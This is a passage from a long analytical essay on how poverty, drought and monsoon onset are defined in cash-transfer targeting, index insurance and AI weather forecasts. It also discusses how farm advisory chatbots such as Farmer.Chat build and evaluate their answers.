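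Novissi paid through phones, so people without one could get nothing. J-PAL puts the share of Togolese households without phones at roughly 15%. The comparison that favours phone records in Togo leaves these households out, because its survey data include only households with a matched number. In Bangladesh, only 4% of households had no phone, and they were on average no poorer than the rest, so ranking them last did little harm to the overall score, but it excluded all of them, including the poor ones.

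Similar methods have spread since. J-PAL reports that a 2025 pilot in the Malawian city of Mzuzu reached 12,800 households and cut the time needed to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half.

### Do villagers mean something else by "poor"?

So far, consumption has been the measure of poverty, and village meetings have done badly by it. But villagers might not accept that measure. The best evidence comes from Indonesia, where the government and a group of economists ran an experiment in 640 sub-villages, neighbourhoods of 54 households on average. Each programme gave a one-off payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage, to roughly 30% of households. A random third of the sub-villages used a proxy means test with 49 indicators, a third held a meeting to rank households, and a third used a hybrid in which officials ran the proxy means test only on the households that the meeting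 had ranked lowest.

Alatas and colleagues counted a household as mis-targeted if it was poor by consumption and got no money, or was not poor and got money. The proxy means test mis-targeted 30% of households, and the meetings mis-targeted about 3 percentage points more. That difference is only weakly significant and amounts to one or two extra mistakes in a sub-village of 54 households. Most of the extra mistakes involved households near the poverty line. Among people living on less than a dollar a day, the meetings did at least as well as the proxy means test. The average consumption of recipients was about the same under both methods.

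Villagers liked the meetings much better. They made 60% fewer complaints, and sub-village heads were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate. This mattered to the government because more than 2,000 village officials had refused to take part in a national cash programme in 2008, in protest at its lists.

The paper sets out the possible disagreement with two welfare functions. The government chooses recipients so as to make the first as large as possible, and the village does the same with the second:

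Government: Uᵍ = Σᵢ λᵢᵍ uᵢᵍ(cᵢ)

Village: Uᶜ = Σᵢ λᵢᶜ uᵢᶜ(cᵢ, Xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the consumption of household i, the function u turns it into well-being, and λᵢ is the household's weight in the total. Xᵢ stands for everything else villagers may care about, such as how much the household could earn or how many dependants it has. If a widow and a married man both live on $2 a day per person, the government's function treats them alike unless it gives one of them a higher weight. In the village's function, the widow can count as poorer because her household has no second earner if the harvest fails.

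A village meeting's choices could differ from the government's list for three reasons. Villagers may not know how much their neighbors consume, they may also care about things other than consumption, or they may favor their friends.

Villagers' ignorance does not seem to be the main reason. Before the programme began, the researchers privately asked villagers to rank eight of their neighbours. These rankings still correlated with measured consumption after the researchers controlled for everything in the proxy means test, so villagers knew things about their neighbours' living standards that the formula left out.

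At the same level of consumption per person, Indonesian villagers ranked widows and households whose head had little schooling as poorer than others. They ranked larger families as richer, which makes sense if five people can share one roof and one cooking fire. In Bangladesh the proxy means test did the opposite and strongly favoured large households. The Indonesian villagers also treated families with ties to local leaders as better off than their consumption implied, perhaps because such families can get help in a bad year.

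Each household also placed itself on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The meeting's ranking agreed with these answers better than the formula's did, by about 0.10 in rank correlation. People presumably know their own consumption, yet their place on the ladder had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with it, compared with 0.45 with their neighbours' private rankings of them.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that villagers use a different concept of poverty. The consumption figure comes from one interview, which may have covered an unusual month. If villagers judge how a family lives over several years, they may be measuring the same thing as the government, but more accurately. The researchers also admit that villagers may simply be using schooling, which is visible, to guess at consumption. Either way, someone who treats the survey figure as the truth would underrate the villagers'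 judgment.

Wiegand (2020), in *Welfare Measurement and Poverty Targeting Based on Participatory Wealth Rankings*, used the same Indonesian data to study what made people satisfied. He estimated how household traits related to the villagers' rankings and used the result to score every household, including those in places that had never held a meeting. In effect, he built a proxy means test that predicted villagers' rankings. Satisfaction was more closely related to how well the recipients matched this score than to how well they matched predicted consumption, even in villages without a meeting. After he accounted for this match, holding a meeting added little to satisfaction.

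Alatas and colleagues had found in the same experiment that satisfaction did not depend on how closely the list resembled the formula's list, and inferred instead that people valued knowing that a local process had taken place. Wiegand's test seems more relevant, since it compares the list with what villagers would have chosen. If he is right, a government could get much of the benefit by collecting rankings in a sample of villages and training its formula on them. However, his result is a correlation, and nobody in the experiment received a list made in this way.

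The Bangladesh study does not fit the Indonesian account well. There too, meetings were more likely than the formula to choose widows and widowers. But when Aiken and colleagues replaced consumption with households' own ratings of their wealth, the meeting still did poorly. Its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.20, against 0.23 for phone records and 0.44 for the proxy means test formula, even though the formula was trained only on consumption. If the meeting had captured a local idea of poverty that consumption misses, it should have done better on this measure.

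Private ratings did better than the meeting. When neighbours rated each other one at a time in the survey, the average rating had a correlation of 0.63 with households' own view. Part of that is automatic, because the average includes the household's own rating, usually alongside about four others. The neighbours' ratings alone had a correlation of 0.23 with consumption, compared with 0.15 for the meeting. So Bangladeshi villagers knew something about each other's poverty, and some of that knowledge may have been lost in the meeting. The researchers think it is also possible that the group gave weight to things other than wealth.

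The Bangladeshi villagers still preferred the meeting. In October 2024, 58% of the people surveyed were satisfied with the meeting and 32% with the phone method, while 79% thought the meeting was fair and 45% thought the phone method was. The comparison is rough, because the meeting paid $9 and the phone method $300, and villagers had heard almost nothing about how the phone method worked. Still, the meeting's higher ratings are striking given its much smaller payment.

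### Elites, tired villagers and the hybrid

The usual objection to village meetings is elite capture, in which leaders steer the money to their relatives and friends. The Indonesian experiment tested this. In a random half of the sub-villages with meetings, the organisers invited everyone, and about 48% of households came. In the other half, the sub-village head chose no more than seven people, typically leaders, teachers and religious figures. The two kinds of meeting made about the same number of mistakes. Leaders and their relatives were about 7% less likely to be on the list after a meeting than under the formula, whatever their actual consumption.

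In Bangladesh the researchers likewise found no sign that meetings left out ethnic minorities or socially isolated households. But people have little reason to fight over $3 or $9. The Indonesian researchers warn that people might learn to manipulate the process, and a monthly payment would give leaders far more reason to try.

Meetings can also favour the people who attend. To test this, the organisers held half of the Indonesian meetings in the daytime, when more women could come. Women's share of attendance rose by about 10 percentage points, to 49%, and the rankings hardly changed.

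Tiredness did more damage. Ranking the households took 1.7 hours on average, and a village of 75 households needs at least 363 comparisons. The organisers had shuffled the household cards, so the researchers could compare households that came up early with those that came up late. The meetings did slightly better than the proxy means test at the start and clearly worse by the end. The last household was about 6 percentage points more likely to be mis-targeted than the first, although chance could explain a gap of that size. Richer households were more likely to become recipients if they came up late. A meeting could deal with this by splitting into groups of 20 or 30 households, but would then have to merge several rankings.

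The hybrid was supposed to combine local knowledge with a check on elite capture, but there was no elite capture to correct. It did about as badly as the meeting at identifying the poor by consumption, satisfied people less, and cost the most, at $166 per sub-village compared with $146 for the formula and $65 for the meeting.

The meetings cost much less than the formula in Indonesia but more in Bangladesh, so the ranking by cost also differs between countries. The costs should include villagers' time too. Aiken and colleagues estimate that counting it at local wages would nearly double the cost of a meeting for the households that attend, and add about 9% to the cost of a proxy means test.

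### Changing the label

A programme for the "ultra-poor" in Balkh province, Afghanistan, relied partly on villages to decide who qualified. A household had to be placed among the extreme poor in a village ranking and then meet three of six official criteria, such as having no adult man with an income or having school-age children who worked for pay. *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2023) treats this status as the correct label and tests how well other methods could identify it among 535 households with phone records.

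In Afghanistan, phone records found 42% of the people whom villagers and officials had agreed were ultra-poor. Measured consumption found 45%, an index of household assets 49%, and all three combined 55%, while a lottery would have found 27%. The Bangladesh study treats consumption as the true measure of poverty, but in Afghanistan it was another imperfect proxy. Phone records look weak in Bangladesh and nearly as good as a consumption survey in Afghanistan, partly because the studies test them against different definitions of poverty.

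Those 535 households all had phones. In the wider survey, 72% of ultra-poor households owned one, compared with 88% of other households. When the researchers added households without phones and put them last in the queue, the phone method did hardly better than chance. Putting them first restored most of its accuracy, but a programme that did this openly would give people a reason to hide their phones.

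Recent work on poverty maps, which estimate the poverty of places rather than households, has the same problem. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) trained a model on phone and satellite data to predict an index of housing and assets from the 2012 census for 13,985 small divisions of Sri Lanka. The model found 83% of the poorest quarter of divisions by that index, compared with 45% found by picking the places that are darkest at night.

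The researchers then checked the index itself and found that it identified only 17 of the 25 sub-districts that were poorest by consumption, so a map that copied the index perfectly would still leave out eight. Every division they labelled as poor was rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from.

The average also hid large regional differences. When the researchers trained the model without one province and tested it there, it found 94% of the poorest quarter in the Western Province, around the capital, but only 46% in the Northern Province, where the civil war did much of its damage. Algama and colleagues propose a process, not yet tried, in which officials use such maps to decide where to send survey teams, talk to the communities before allocating money, offer a route of appeal, and never refuse a household on a low score alone.

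Most of the comparisons above fix the number of recipients in advance, although the Togo study also looked for the best share of people to pay. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) argue that planners should choose the number of recipients along with the size of the grant and the quality of the prediction, by working out where the next dollar does most good. In a simple model with a fixed grant, a programme that serves few people gains far more from extra places than from better predictions. With a fixed budget, however, extra places mean smaller grants. A lottery in Cox's Bazar that paid 52% of households would have reached as large a share of the poor as the proxy means test, but with about $96 each instead of $229.

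Wiegand's tables report how Indonesian villagers answered when asked whether the number of households on the list was too small, correct or too large. Under all three methods, the average answer lay between "too small" and "correct", and the sub-village heads leaned towards "too small". The meetings had let villagers decide who was poorest, but the government had already fixed how many households would be paid.

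## What counts as a drought in a satellite model?

Drought insurers have to decide which seasons were bad, just as officials who give cash to the poor have to decide which households are poor. An ordinary insurer sends someone to look at the damage, but in a district of 50,000 tiny farms the visits could cost more than the claims. With index insurance, the insurer and the customer instead agree in advance on a measurement, such as a satellite's estimate of the rain that falls on a district between December and February, and the insurer pays whenever the measurement drops below an agreed level. This makes payment quick and cheap, and a farmer cannot get more money by neglecting her crop.

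The main weakness is basis risk, the gap between the measurement and the loss. A farmer may lose her whole harvest and get nothing because enough rain fell on the rest of the district. Malawi had this problem with an earlier four-year drought contract, which used a national average. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, the contract never paid because whenever one region was dry, another had enough rain to keep the average up.

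Poor measurement causes some basis risk, but in Malawi's next contract the rainfall figures were fine and the problem was the definition of a crop.

### The reference crop

African Risk Capacity, an agency that the African Union set up in 2012, has an insurance company that sells drought cover to governments. Its software, Africa RiskView, turns satellite estimates of rainfall into a Water Requirements Satisfaction Index (WRSI), which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization originally developed. The index is the percentage of a crop's water need that the season met:

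WRSI = 100 × Σ Aₜ / Σ (Kₜ × Eₜ)

The sums run over the ten-day periods from sowing to harvest. Eₜ is the water that sun and wind would draw from a standard well-watered surface in period t. Kₜ is a coefficient for the crop, low for seedlings, highest around flowering and lower again as the grain dries. The product of the two is the crop's water need. Aₜ is the water the crop gets from rain and from moisture left in the soil, and it cannot exceed the need. A crop that gets all the water it needs in every period scores 100.

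Both Kₜ and the length of the season depend on the crop, so someone has to choose a reference crop before the software can produce a result. For Malawi in 2015, this was maize that ripens in 120 to 140 days. According to Reeves, the model also assumed that farmers sow in the first ten-day period with 20 mm of rain, that 95% of the rain soaks into the ground, and that the soil can carry over at most 50 mm from one period to the next.

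People wrote every rule in this model, which involves no machine learning. This makes it easy to see what a category does by changing the crop, keeping everything else the same and recalculating.

Suppose two neighbours sow maize on the same day, one with a 90-day variety and the other with a 130-day variety. It rains well for 30 days, not at all for the next 30, and then well until both have harvested. The soil holds 50 mm of usable water when the dry spell begins. The table applies the calculation above to invented quantities.

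| | 90-day maize | 130-day maize |
|---|---|---|
| Water needed over the whole season | 300 mm | 400 mm |
| Water needed during the dry spell | 150 mm | 90 mm |
| Water available from the soil | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| Shortfall | 100 mm | 40 mm |
| WRSI | 67 | 90 |

The dry month comes when the fast maize is flowering and needs the most water. The slow maize is still putting out leaves, and by the time it flowers the rain has returned. If a normal score is 85 for either crop, the first farmer has had a drought and her neighbour has not. An insurer who assumes that everyone grows the slow maize will record no drought. Even the score of 67 may understate the damage, because the index gives a missing millimetre the same weight at flowering as at ripening, when it does less harm.

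### Malawi, 2015–16

Malawi paid $4.7 million for a year of drought insurance. The insurer would pay if the software estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million. The government would then receive about 27% of the cost above $58.58 million, up to $30 million.

The season was very dry. In April 2016 the president declared an emergency, and in May a national committee that included UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people, out of about 17 million, would need food aid. The software's figure was 20,594 people, and the insurer paid nothing. All of those people were in two central districts, although the committee had found the south worst hit.

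It then looked into the discrepancy and reported that the satellite data agreed with Malawi's rain gauges and that the software had worked as expected given its settings (African Risk Capacity, 2016). It also ran household surveys with researchers from the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources, who found that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days. Reeves gives the share as 60% of the maize planted. Correcting the crop raised the estimate from 20,594 people to about 2 million, and in November 2016 the insurer announced a payout of about $8.1 million.

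The money arrived in January 2017. Malawi had planned to receive it in May 2016 and start distributing food by August. It was about 2% of the $395 million that the government and the UN estimated the response would cost.

The corrected figure was still 4.5 million people below the committee's. Part of that gap is deliberate, because the software is designed to count only people harmed by that season's lack of rain. It leaves out families who had not recovered from the previous year's floods and drought, and people who could no longer afford maize after the price rose by more than 60%. Another part arose because the software compared the season with the median of the previous five, most of which had been drier than the long-run average, so only two districts came out below "normal". With this benchmark, a place that is often short of rain needs a worse season to be counted as in drought.

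The crop alone may not explain the change. The insurer had earlier found that switching to hybrid maize raised the count, but not enough to trigger a payout. In September 2016 a Malawian newspaper quoted the finance minister saying that the two sides had agreed on $4 million. Reeves takes this as a sign of bargaining, but the insurer told him that there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop.

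Outside evidence supports the idea that the crop matters a great deal. *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis Framework & Application to Africa RiskView* (Bavandi, 2017) reports a five-day World Bank review in which Bavandi changed the software's settings one at a time. For Malawian maize, the length of the growing cycle mattered most. In bad years, changing a single setting could change the estimated cost by as much as $115 million, when the average estimate was $78 million.

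With the old settings, the software's estimates for those bad years had differed from the historical figures by only 13% on average. A model can evidently fit past droughts quite well even when it assumes a crop that farmers are giving up. The insurer suggested that its own focus on matching past droughts might have caused the mistake.

### National experts and farmers

ActionAid called the policy an experiment that had failed Malawi. It described the software as a "black box" that even the government's experts repeatedly asked for more help understanding, and criticised the lack of a procedure for reviewing wrong results. It also objected that rural communities had no part in choosing the settings.

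Its broader complaint was that insurance is the wrong tool for droughts this frequent, whatever reference crop or other settings the model uses. It could quote a cost-benefit analysis that the insurer had commissioned, whose authors thought a regular budget more suitable for losses expected every five years or so.

The insurer rejected the findings and said it had worked closely with technical experts in Malawi to customise the model, according to VOA's *Drought Insurance 'An Experiment That Failed' in Malawi*. The insurer's 2016 statement describes the model as customised "for and by each country".

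Both accounts of who took part can be true. Officials agreed to the reference crop, and farmers had no say in it. Officials were a good source for rainfall records and the history of past emergencies, but not for what people had sown last November. They might have guessed that farmers had switched to hybrid seed, since the government had been subsidising it for a decade, but the insurer said that nobody had data on the change when it set up the model.

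Women farmers in two districts told ActionAid that local maize withstood drought better and that hybrids yielded more in a good year. They knew nothing about the policy, but they could still answer the question "What maize did you plant, and how long does it take to ripen?" A few hundred answers would have exposed the problem before the contract began, but the insurer paid for much the same survey only after the drought.

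Even the officials had limited influence. Some told Reeves that they had wanted to use rain gauges but were offered a choice of three satellite datasets instead. They had also wanted separate cover for different regions, because the earlier contract had used a national average. The insurer said that the regional question had come up but had not been discussed thoroughly.

Malawi dropped the insurance for 2016–17 but had rejoined the scheme by 2020–21, when the model used different settings. African Risk Capacity's *Africa RiskView End of Season Report* describes two reference crops, 100-day and 120-day maize, and a benchmark based on ten years instead of five. The software now treated sowing as successful only if at least 5 mm of rain fell in each of the two periods after the first 20 mm. The insurer also compares the model's results with reports from the ground at the end of every insured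 season.

These changes deal with several of the faults that Reeves described. The 2020–21 season hardly tested them, though, because Malawi had 168% of its normal rainfall. The settings also still depend on a guess that farmers sow at the first opportunity, but a family waiting for seed or a borrowed hoe will sow later.

### Letting farmers name the bad years

Another way to build an index is to ask farmers which years were bad and then look for a satellite measurement that identifies the same years. The International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University has worked this way for more than a decade, notably in Ethiopia with the World Food Programme and Oxfam America. The index then depends on the accuracy of farmers' memories, as the index in Malawi depended on the reference crop.

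*Farmer Perception, Recollection, and Remote Sensing in Weather Index Insurance* (2018) reports a test in 81 villages in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. In each village, the organisers gathered women and men of different ages, including both landowners and labourers. They used games and the dates of well-known events to help people remember, and asked the group to agree on the eight worst drought years since 1983. The researchers then checked whether villages were more likely to name years in which satellites had recorded little rain.

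They were, and the relationship was statistically significant. A second rainfall dataset and satellite measures of soil moisture and field greenness showed the same relationship, but a measure of evaporation did not. The match was weak overall. Satellite error may explain some of that, since the rainfall dataset used for the Ethiopian insurance recorded 24% less rain than gauges did in another Ethiopian study.

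The organisers went back to 21 of the 81 villages in later years, and people named substantially different bad years. In the first round, the bad years were mostly those with little rain in June and July, while in the second, rain in late August and September mattered more. An insurer who relied on either round alone could have covered the wrong half of the season. When the researchers combined the rounds, both periods mattered about equally and the fit improved a good deal. The 42 meetings in 21 villages were about as informative as single meetings in all 81.

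Some of this inconsistency arose because the organisers concentrated on the past 15 years in the first round and the past 30 in the second. But people also remember events as earlier or later than they were, assign too many to memorable dates, and stay close to the first year somebody mentions. Rahel Diro, who works on insurance at IRI, says in IRI's *Insurance Tools for Climate Adaptation* that farmers may remember a food shortage 30 years ago but not whether drought, pests or floods caused it. Farmers who expect insurance also have a reason to report many droughts. As with farmers' rankings of crop varieties, many answers together are useful even though any single one is unreliable.

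IRI has since turned the method into software that local experts can use, including versions for Senegal and Madagascar. The largest exercise it describes is in Zambia, where the government held discussions in more than one in seven villages. Zambian experts compared the answers within each district, read the meeting notes, followed up on odd results and settled on one list of bad years for each district. They then looked for the satellite data and the part of the season that best matched the list, checked these choices against official yields, and planned to send the result to insurers as a specification.

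When experts clean the lists of drought years that farmers named in meetings, they take back some of the power the meetings gave farmers. If one village names 2009 and its neighbours don't, its farmers may have misremembered, or the village may have had a local drought. Experts drop the year from the district list either way. If the drought was real, the village bears the basis risk, meaning it can suffer a loss that the insurance doesn't cover.

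IRI, describing its own method, says that farmers can design indexes at least as good as any that international experts have provided. Diro mentions a match of 85% for a very good index and 67% for one that might still be acceptable in some places. The designers choose the index partly because it matches the farmers' years, so a high match with those years is weak evidence that it will work in the next drought.

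In a pilot for groundnut farmers in southern Madagascar, the farmers had said that they usually planted in November, so the designers based the index on the driest 30 days between 1 December and 28 February. In 2020–21, according to IRI, farmers reported that the rain started on 17 January and that they planted on 18 February. They also reported crop damage from lack of rain, but the index did not trigger a payout.

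Two things seem to have gone wrong. Farmers reported a dry December, which should have produced a very low 30-day total, but three satellite datasets showed average to below-average rainfall for November and December. The index also stopped counting on 28 February, before a crop planted on 18 February would do most of its growing. The designers had asked farmers about an ordinary year, but the planting date is one of the main things a drought changes. IRI concluded that index designers should look more closely at the planting period and collect farmers' reports more systematically, which the pandemic had made difficult.

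### When does the monsoon begin?

Farmers in most of India have to decide when to sow, and the danger is a false start, in which a few wet days bring up seedlings and two dry weeks kill them. In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent weekly AI forecasts of the local start of the monsoon, its "onset", to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Somebody had to define onset first. The definition is in Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. Onset is the first day, with at least 1 mm of rain, of the first five-day wet spell that meets these conditions:

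- The spell brings at least as much rain as a typical five-day wet spell in that place.
- No ten-day stretch with less than 5 mm in total follows within 30 days.
- The India Meteorological Department has already declared that the monsoon has reached Kerala, the southern state where it normally arrives first.

The first two conditions come from a definition by the climate researchers Moron and Robertson, who counted from 1 April. The forecasting researchers added the third. In focus groups, farmers had generally not regarded rain in April or May as monsoon rain, so a forecast of it would probably not have changed what they did. Farmers' own idea of a season changed the label that the model learned to predict, but not the 5 mm or ten-day thresholds, although a farmer on sandy soil might lose her seedlings in a week.

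The ministry led the project. *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, reports that a team from the university led the choice of models, with researchers from Berkeley and two Indian institutes. They chose Google's NeuralGCM and a model from the European weather centre, ECMWF.

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) sets out the simpler definition of monsoon onset that had been used to compare the candidates. It drops the dry-spell condition, which would require a forecast reaching another 30 days ahead, and counts the first sufficiently wet spell after 2 June, the median onset date for Kerala. This removes about 74% of false starts, but it misses any real onset in May, as in 2025, when the monsoon reached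 the mainland on 24 May.

Unlike the Malawian software, this system uses machine learning. The AI models predict rain, and a regression trained on past onset dates combines their predictions with a statistical model of what a farmer would expect anyway. The statistical model accounts for the farmer knowing that the rains haven't come yet. In one region, if the rains had not started by 26 June, it gave a 42% chance of onset in the following week, compared with 9% from the historical record alone. Beyond a week ahead, the combined forecast reliably beat the statistical model, but the AI models alone did not. In 2025, the combined forecast predicted an unusual pause of more than two weeks in the monsoon's advance.

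Each forecast covered a square about 200 km across. The team left out areas where the start of the rains varies a lot within a square, or where dry spells often follow the first rains. Farmers in those areas may need a warning about false starts more than most farmers do.

The weather department also has its own official onset, which depends on broader weather patterns and did not always match the forecasters' definition. After discussions with stakeholders, the messages to each square continued until the department had declared onset over at least half of it. Some farmers therefore received forecasts of an onset that had already happened by the forecasters' definition. In seven squares it had come before the first message, and in five more a message went out one to three days too late. Aitken and colleagues excluded these forecasts when they scored the model, which is fair to the model but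 means the score leaves out some of the messages farmers received.

They also use an unusual measure of success, which is whether farmers change their decisions. They argue that if farmers understand a forecast correctly, such a change shows that the forecast was useful. One season's yields may not show this, because a cautious farmer might sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* reports a minister's statement that 31% to 52% of farmers had adjusted their planting decisions. Unlike a yield target, this measure lets farmers choose their own goals. But it depends on the farmer and the forecaster meaning the same thing by "onset", because a change of plan based on a misunderstanding would also count as a success.

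In May 2026 the weather department launched its own AI onset forecasts jointly with the ministry. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that they come out every Wednesday, look up to four weeks ahead and cover 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in 15 states and one Union Territory. The department describes them as forecasts of "monsoon progression", which sounds closer to its official definition of onset than to the one built around sowing. It plans to share them with farmers through the ministry's data services and AgriStack. If AgriStack's list of landholders determines who gets them, the man in Indore will receive the forecasts, but the couple who sow his field will have to ask him for them.

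## Whose knowledge do farm chatbots and crop-image models hold?

Farmers in the same square of the map all receive the same monsoon forecast, but a farmer using an advisory chatbot can ask about whatever worries her, in her own words. Other people have already decided which words the software recognises, which documents it searches and what a good answer looks like, so the categories are less her own than they appear.

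Farmer.Chat, which the non-profit Digital Green developed with Microsoft Research, is one of the largest of these services. By September 2024 it had answered more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 farmers in four countries, according to *Farmer.Chat* (2024). Digital Green now counts more than a million users. Most of their questions are about pests, fertiliser, crop care at particular stages, weather and livestock, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*.

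### How a question becomes an answer

Farmer.Chat is one of the five services in Kenya and Bihar that Collis and colleagues describe, which all work in much the same way. In their example, a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones the service because the rain is late and asks in Swahili when to plant. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and another model translates it into English. Another component classifies the question as one about beans that needs weather data, and requests a forecast from an outside provider. The system then searches a collection of farming documents and finds a planting calendar for beans in Kenya. A large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, writes an answer from the calendar and the forecast. Two more models translate the answer into Swahili and read it aloud. The farmer hears it 5 to 8 seconds after asking.

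Developers call the search step retrieval-augmented generation. It gives them more control, because the answer should come from documents they have checked, and it leaves a record they can review when something goes wrong. But the search can still fetch the wrong passage, and the model can still make things up.

The five teams found English, Hindi and Swahili fairly easy to work with, but Gikuyu, spoken in central Kenya, and Bhojpuri, spoken in Bihar, were much harder. For Gikuyu, Digital Green and two partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and built the best speech recogniser available for the language at the time. Results were much worse when they fed its transcripts into translation software, perhaps because some transcripts had a bar over vowels where Gikuyu writers put a tilde. A native speaker can tell which word is meant, but the software gave substantially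 different translations depending on the mark.

The software also made errors in Hindi, hearing one pronunciation of "mushroom" as the word for mosquitoes and so searching for the wrong subject. Two leading translation systems turned some spellings of the word for paddy into "money". Developers can fix these errors by adding words to a dictionary. Names that a few villages use for a pest, a disease or a kind of soil are harder to handle, because they may not be written down anywhere. Collis and colleagues want language models that cope better with such names. The Kenyan services take their soil data from a digital map, so a farmer's own name for her soil may have no effect on the answer.

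The documents probably shape the answer most. Most teams collected between a few dozen and more than 100 sources, often manuals and guidelines from government agencies, national institutes such as Kenya's KALRO, or CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centres. Qualified staff had to check them for wrong or outdated advice. Most of the good, current material existed only in English, though one team also made Swahili documents searchable. Collis and colleagues warn that translation cannot make up for a collection that leaves out key crops or practical advice for the region.

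Suppose the two sisters with the half hectare of maize and beans phoned to ask when to sow beans between rows of maize. The software would have to recognise that the question concerned both crops, and a useful answer would depend on whether a research institute had studied the mixture and written it up. The sisters' neighbours may have been sowing that way for decades, but their knowledge is in the collection only if somebody has documented it.

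### Who writes the right answers?

To compare models, developers need reference answers, which serve as labels. Collis and colleagues describe a set of 114 questions with answers, all in English. Agronomists in Kenya and India chose some of the questions, and others were common among the 28,896 that farmers had asked the five services. The agronomists wrote all the reference answers and graded various language models' answers for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility. Farmers therefore had some influence on the questions but did not help decide what counted as a good answer.

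The agronomists rated all the models very highly and found no statistically significant differences between them. These ratings suggest that the models have good general knowledge of farming, but the test may have missed some of the problems farmers have. In a survey of more than 800 users of the five services, 33% said some of the information was not easy to understand, and less educated farmers were more likely to say so. The agronomists judged English text, whereas many of the farmers would have received a translation.

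The team also found it hard to write non-trivial questions with a single correct answer. The right amount of fertiliser depends on what grew on the plot last year, how much the farmer has already applied, and what she can afford or get through a government scheme. A reference answer has to assume some of these facts. If it assumes a farmer who can buy three bags, a model that recommends three will score well, though a farmer who can afford only one needs different advice.

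Digital Green has built a much larger set, with 5,000 questions and answers for Bihar by April 2025. It started from more than 2.2 million farmer queries, which brought in a wider range of questions, and reviewers from several disciplines checked every answer under guidelines that cover gender and equity. But a larger set may not reveal what the manuals leave out, because reviewers with the same training as the manuals' writers may leave out the same things.

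Scoring thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers also automate it. Collis and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the agronomists' grades. Counting the words an answer shared with the reference answer was a poor guide, since the same advice can be phrased in many ways. Using another language model as judge worked better, but its agreement with the agronomists was still only low to medium on several criteria. The agronomists' grades were also labels, and carried any blind spots the agronomists had. Kpodo (2026), in *Beyond the model*, an article for CGIAR, points out that most such testing concentrates on technical accuracy and often ignores ease of use, language and trust, although these determine whether a farmer uses the service.

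### Advice for one farmer at a time

Agricultural extension brings research and advice to farmers, and much of the field now favours group learning in which farmers produce knowledge too. High, Singh and Nemes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, classify advisory tools partly by where the knowledge comes from. Their detailed study of Farmer.Chat found that it gives people more access to advice and makes the advice more personal, but "still leans towards individualised, one-way communication".

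They would like such tools to support double-loop learning, in which people question the goal as well as the method. A chatbot can tell the sisters how to get more maize from their field, but a meeting of women who farm the same hillside might conclude that they should grow less maize. *Asking the right questions*, which draws on discussions the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) held with people working on these tools, raises a similar concern. Farmers have long learned from each other by watching, arguing and comparing notes, and one-to-one advice tends to bypass this.

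Farmers make up for some of this themselves. In 2025 the research company 60 Decibels interviewed 450 Kenyan users of Farmer.Chat by phone, and 79% had passed on its advice in the previous 30 days (*Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study*, 2025). So the advice reaches groups, but it is much less clear that their conclusions get back to the manuals. If the neighbours decide that a recommended bean variety fails on their slope, the next farmer to ask may still get the same recommendation.

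A person between the chatbot and the farmer could help with this. In Ghana, the developers of Pezego had extension officers check the AI's draft answers before farmers received them. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) reports that the 36 farmers surveyed strongly agreed that this increased their trust. The paper says this proves that purely automated advice lacks credibility, but 36 people's opinions of one system are too little evidence for that claim. The officers' checks would do more for local knowledge if the developers added the corrections to the document collection.

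### Does the advice change what farmers do?

Of the Farmer.Chat users 60 Decibels interviewed, 70% said they had applied its advice in the last 30 days, 96% said their way of farming had improved, and 78% said the advice had made their last season much better. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the reported improvement may have come from other causes, such as good rain. The respondents had also chosen to use the app and agreed to be interviewed, which may have made their answers more favourable.

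The company took each farmer's latest questions from Digital Green's records, asked what the farmer had done about them, and compared this with the answer on file. Two-thirds had acted on an answer, and for 49% of all the farmers the action matched the recommendation at least partly. This method goes further than most surveys do, and is a better test than asking whether the advice was useful. But it treats the app's answer as the standard, so a farmer who thought the advice wrong for her land and did something better would count as "no match".

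The survey sample also included few women (28%) and almost no one without schooling (1%), while 51% had a university or polytechnic education. The women were more satisfied than the men, and more likely to say that the app met all their farming needs (51% against 37%). They were also much more likely to have first heard of Farmer.Chat at a training session, so the trainers may deserve some of the credit.

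Many poorer farmers could not use the app. Stewart Collis of the Gates Foundation, who co-wrote the report on the five services, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that in some places about 60% of the farming population still have basic phones (Qian, 2026). A telephone line like the one in the bean example can reach these farmers, but they cannot use it to send a photograph of a sick leaf.

Trials that compare farmers with and without a service are the best evidence on yields and income, but most finished trials tested older kinds of digital advice. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion piece, cites more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries and a meta-analysis that found higher yields overall. It also names services that achieved little, such as text messages in India and videos in Burkina Faso. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025),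 in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomised the rollout of a phone service among 13,675 rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. The service significantly improved farmers' knowledge and their use of recommended practices. *Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (2026) reports on a trial with 1,760 households in eastern Uttar Pradesh that compared advice through an agent, through an app that farmers used themselves, and through both. Farmers who used the app, directly or through someone else, became more aware of land-conserving practices and adopted them more than farmers in the control villages.

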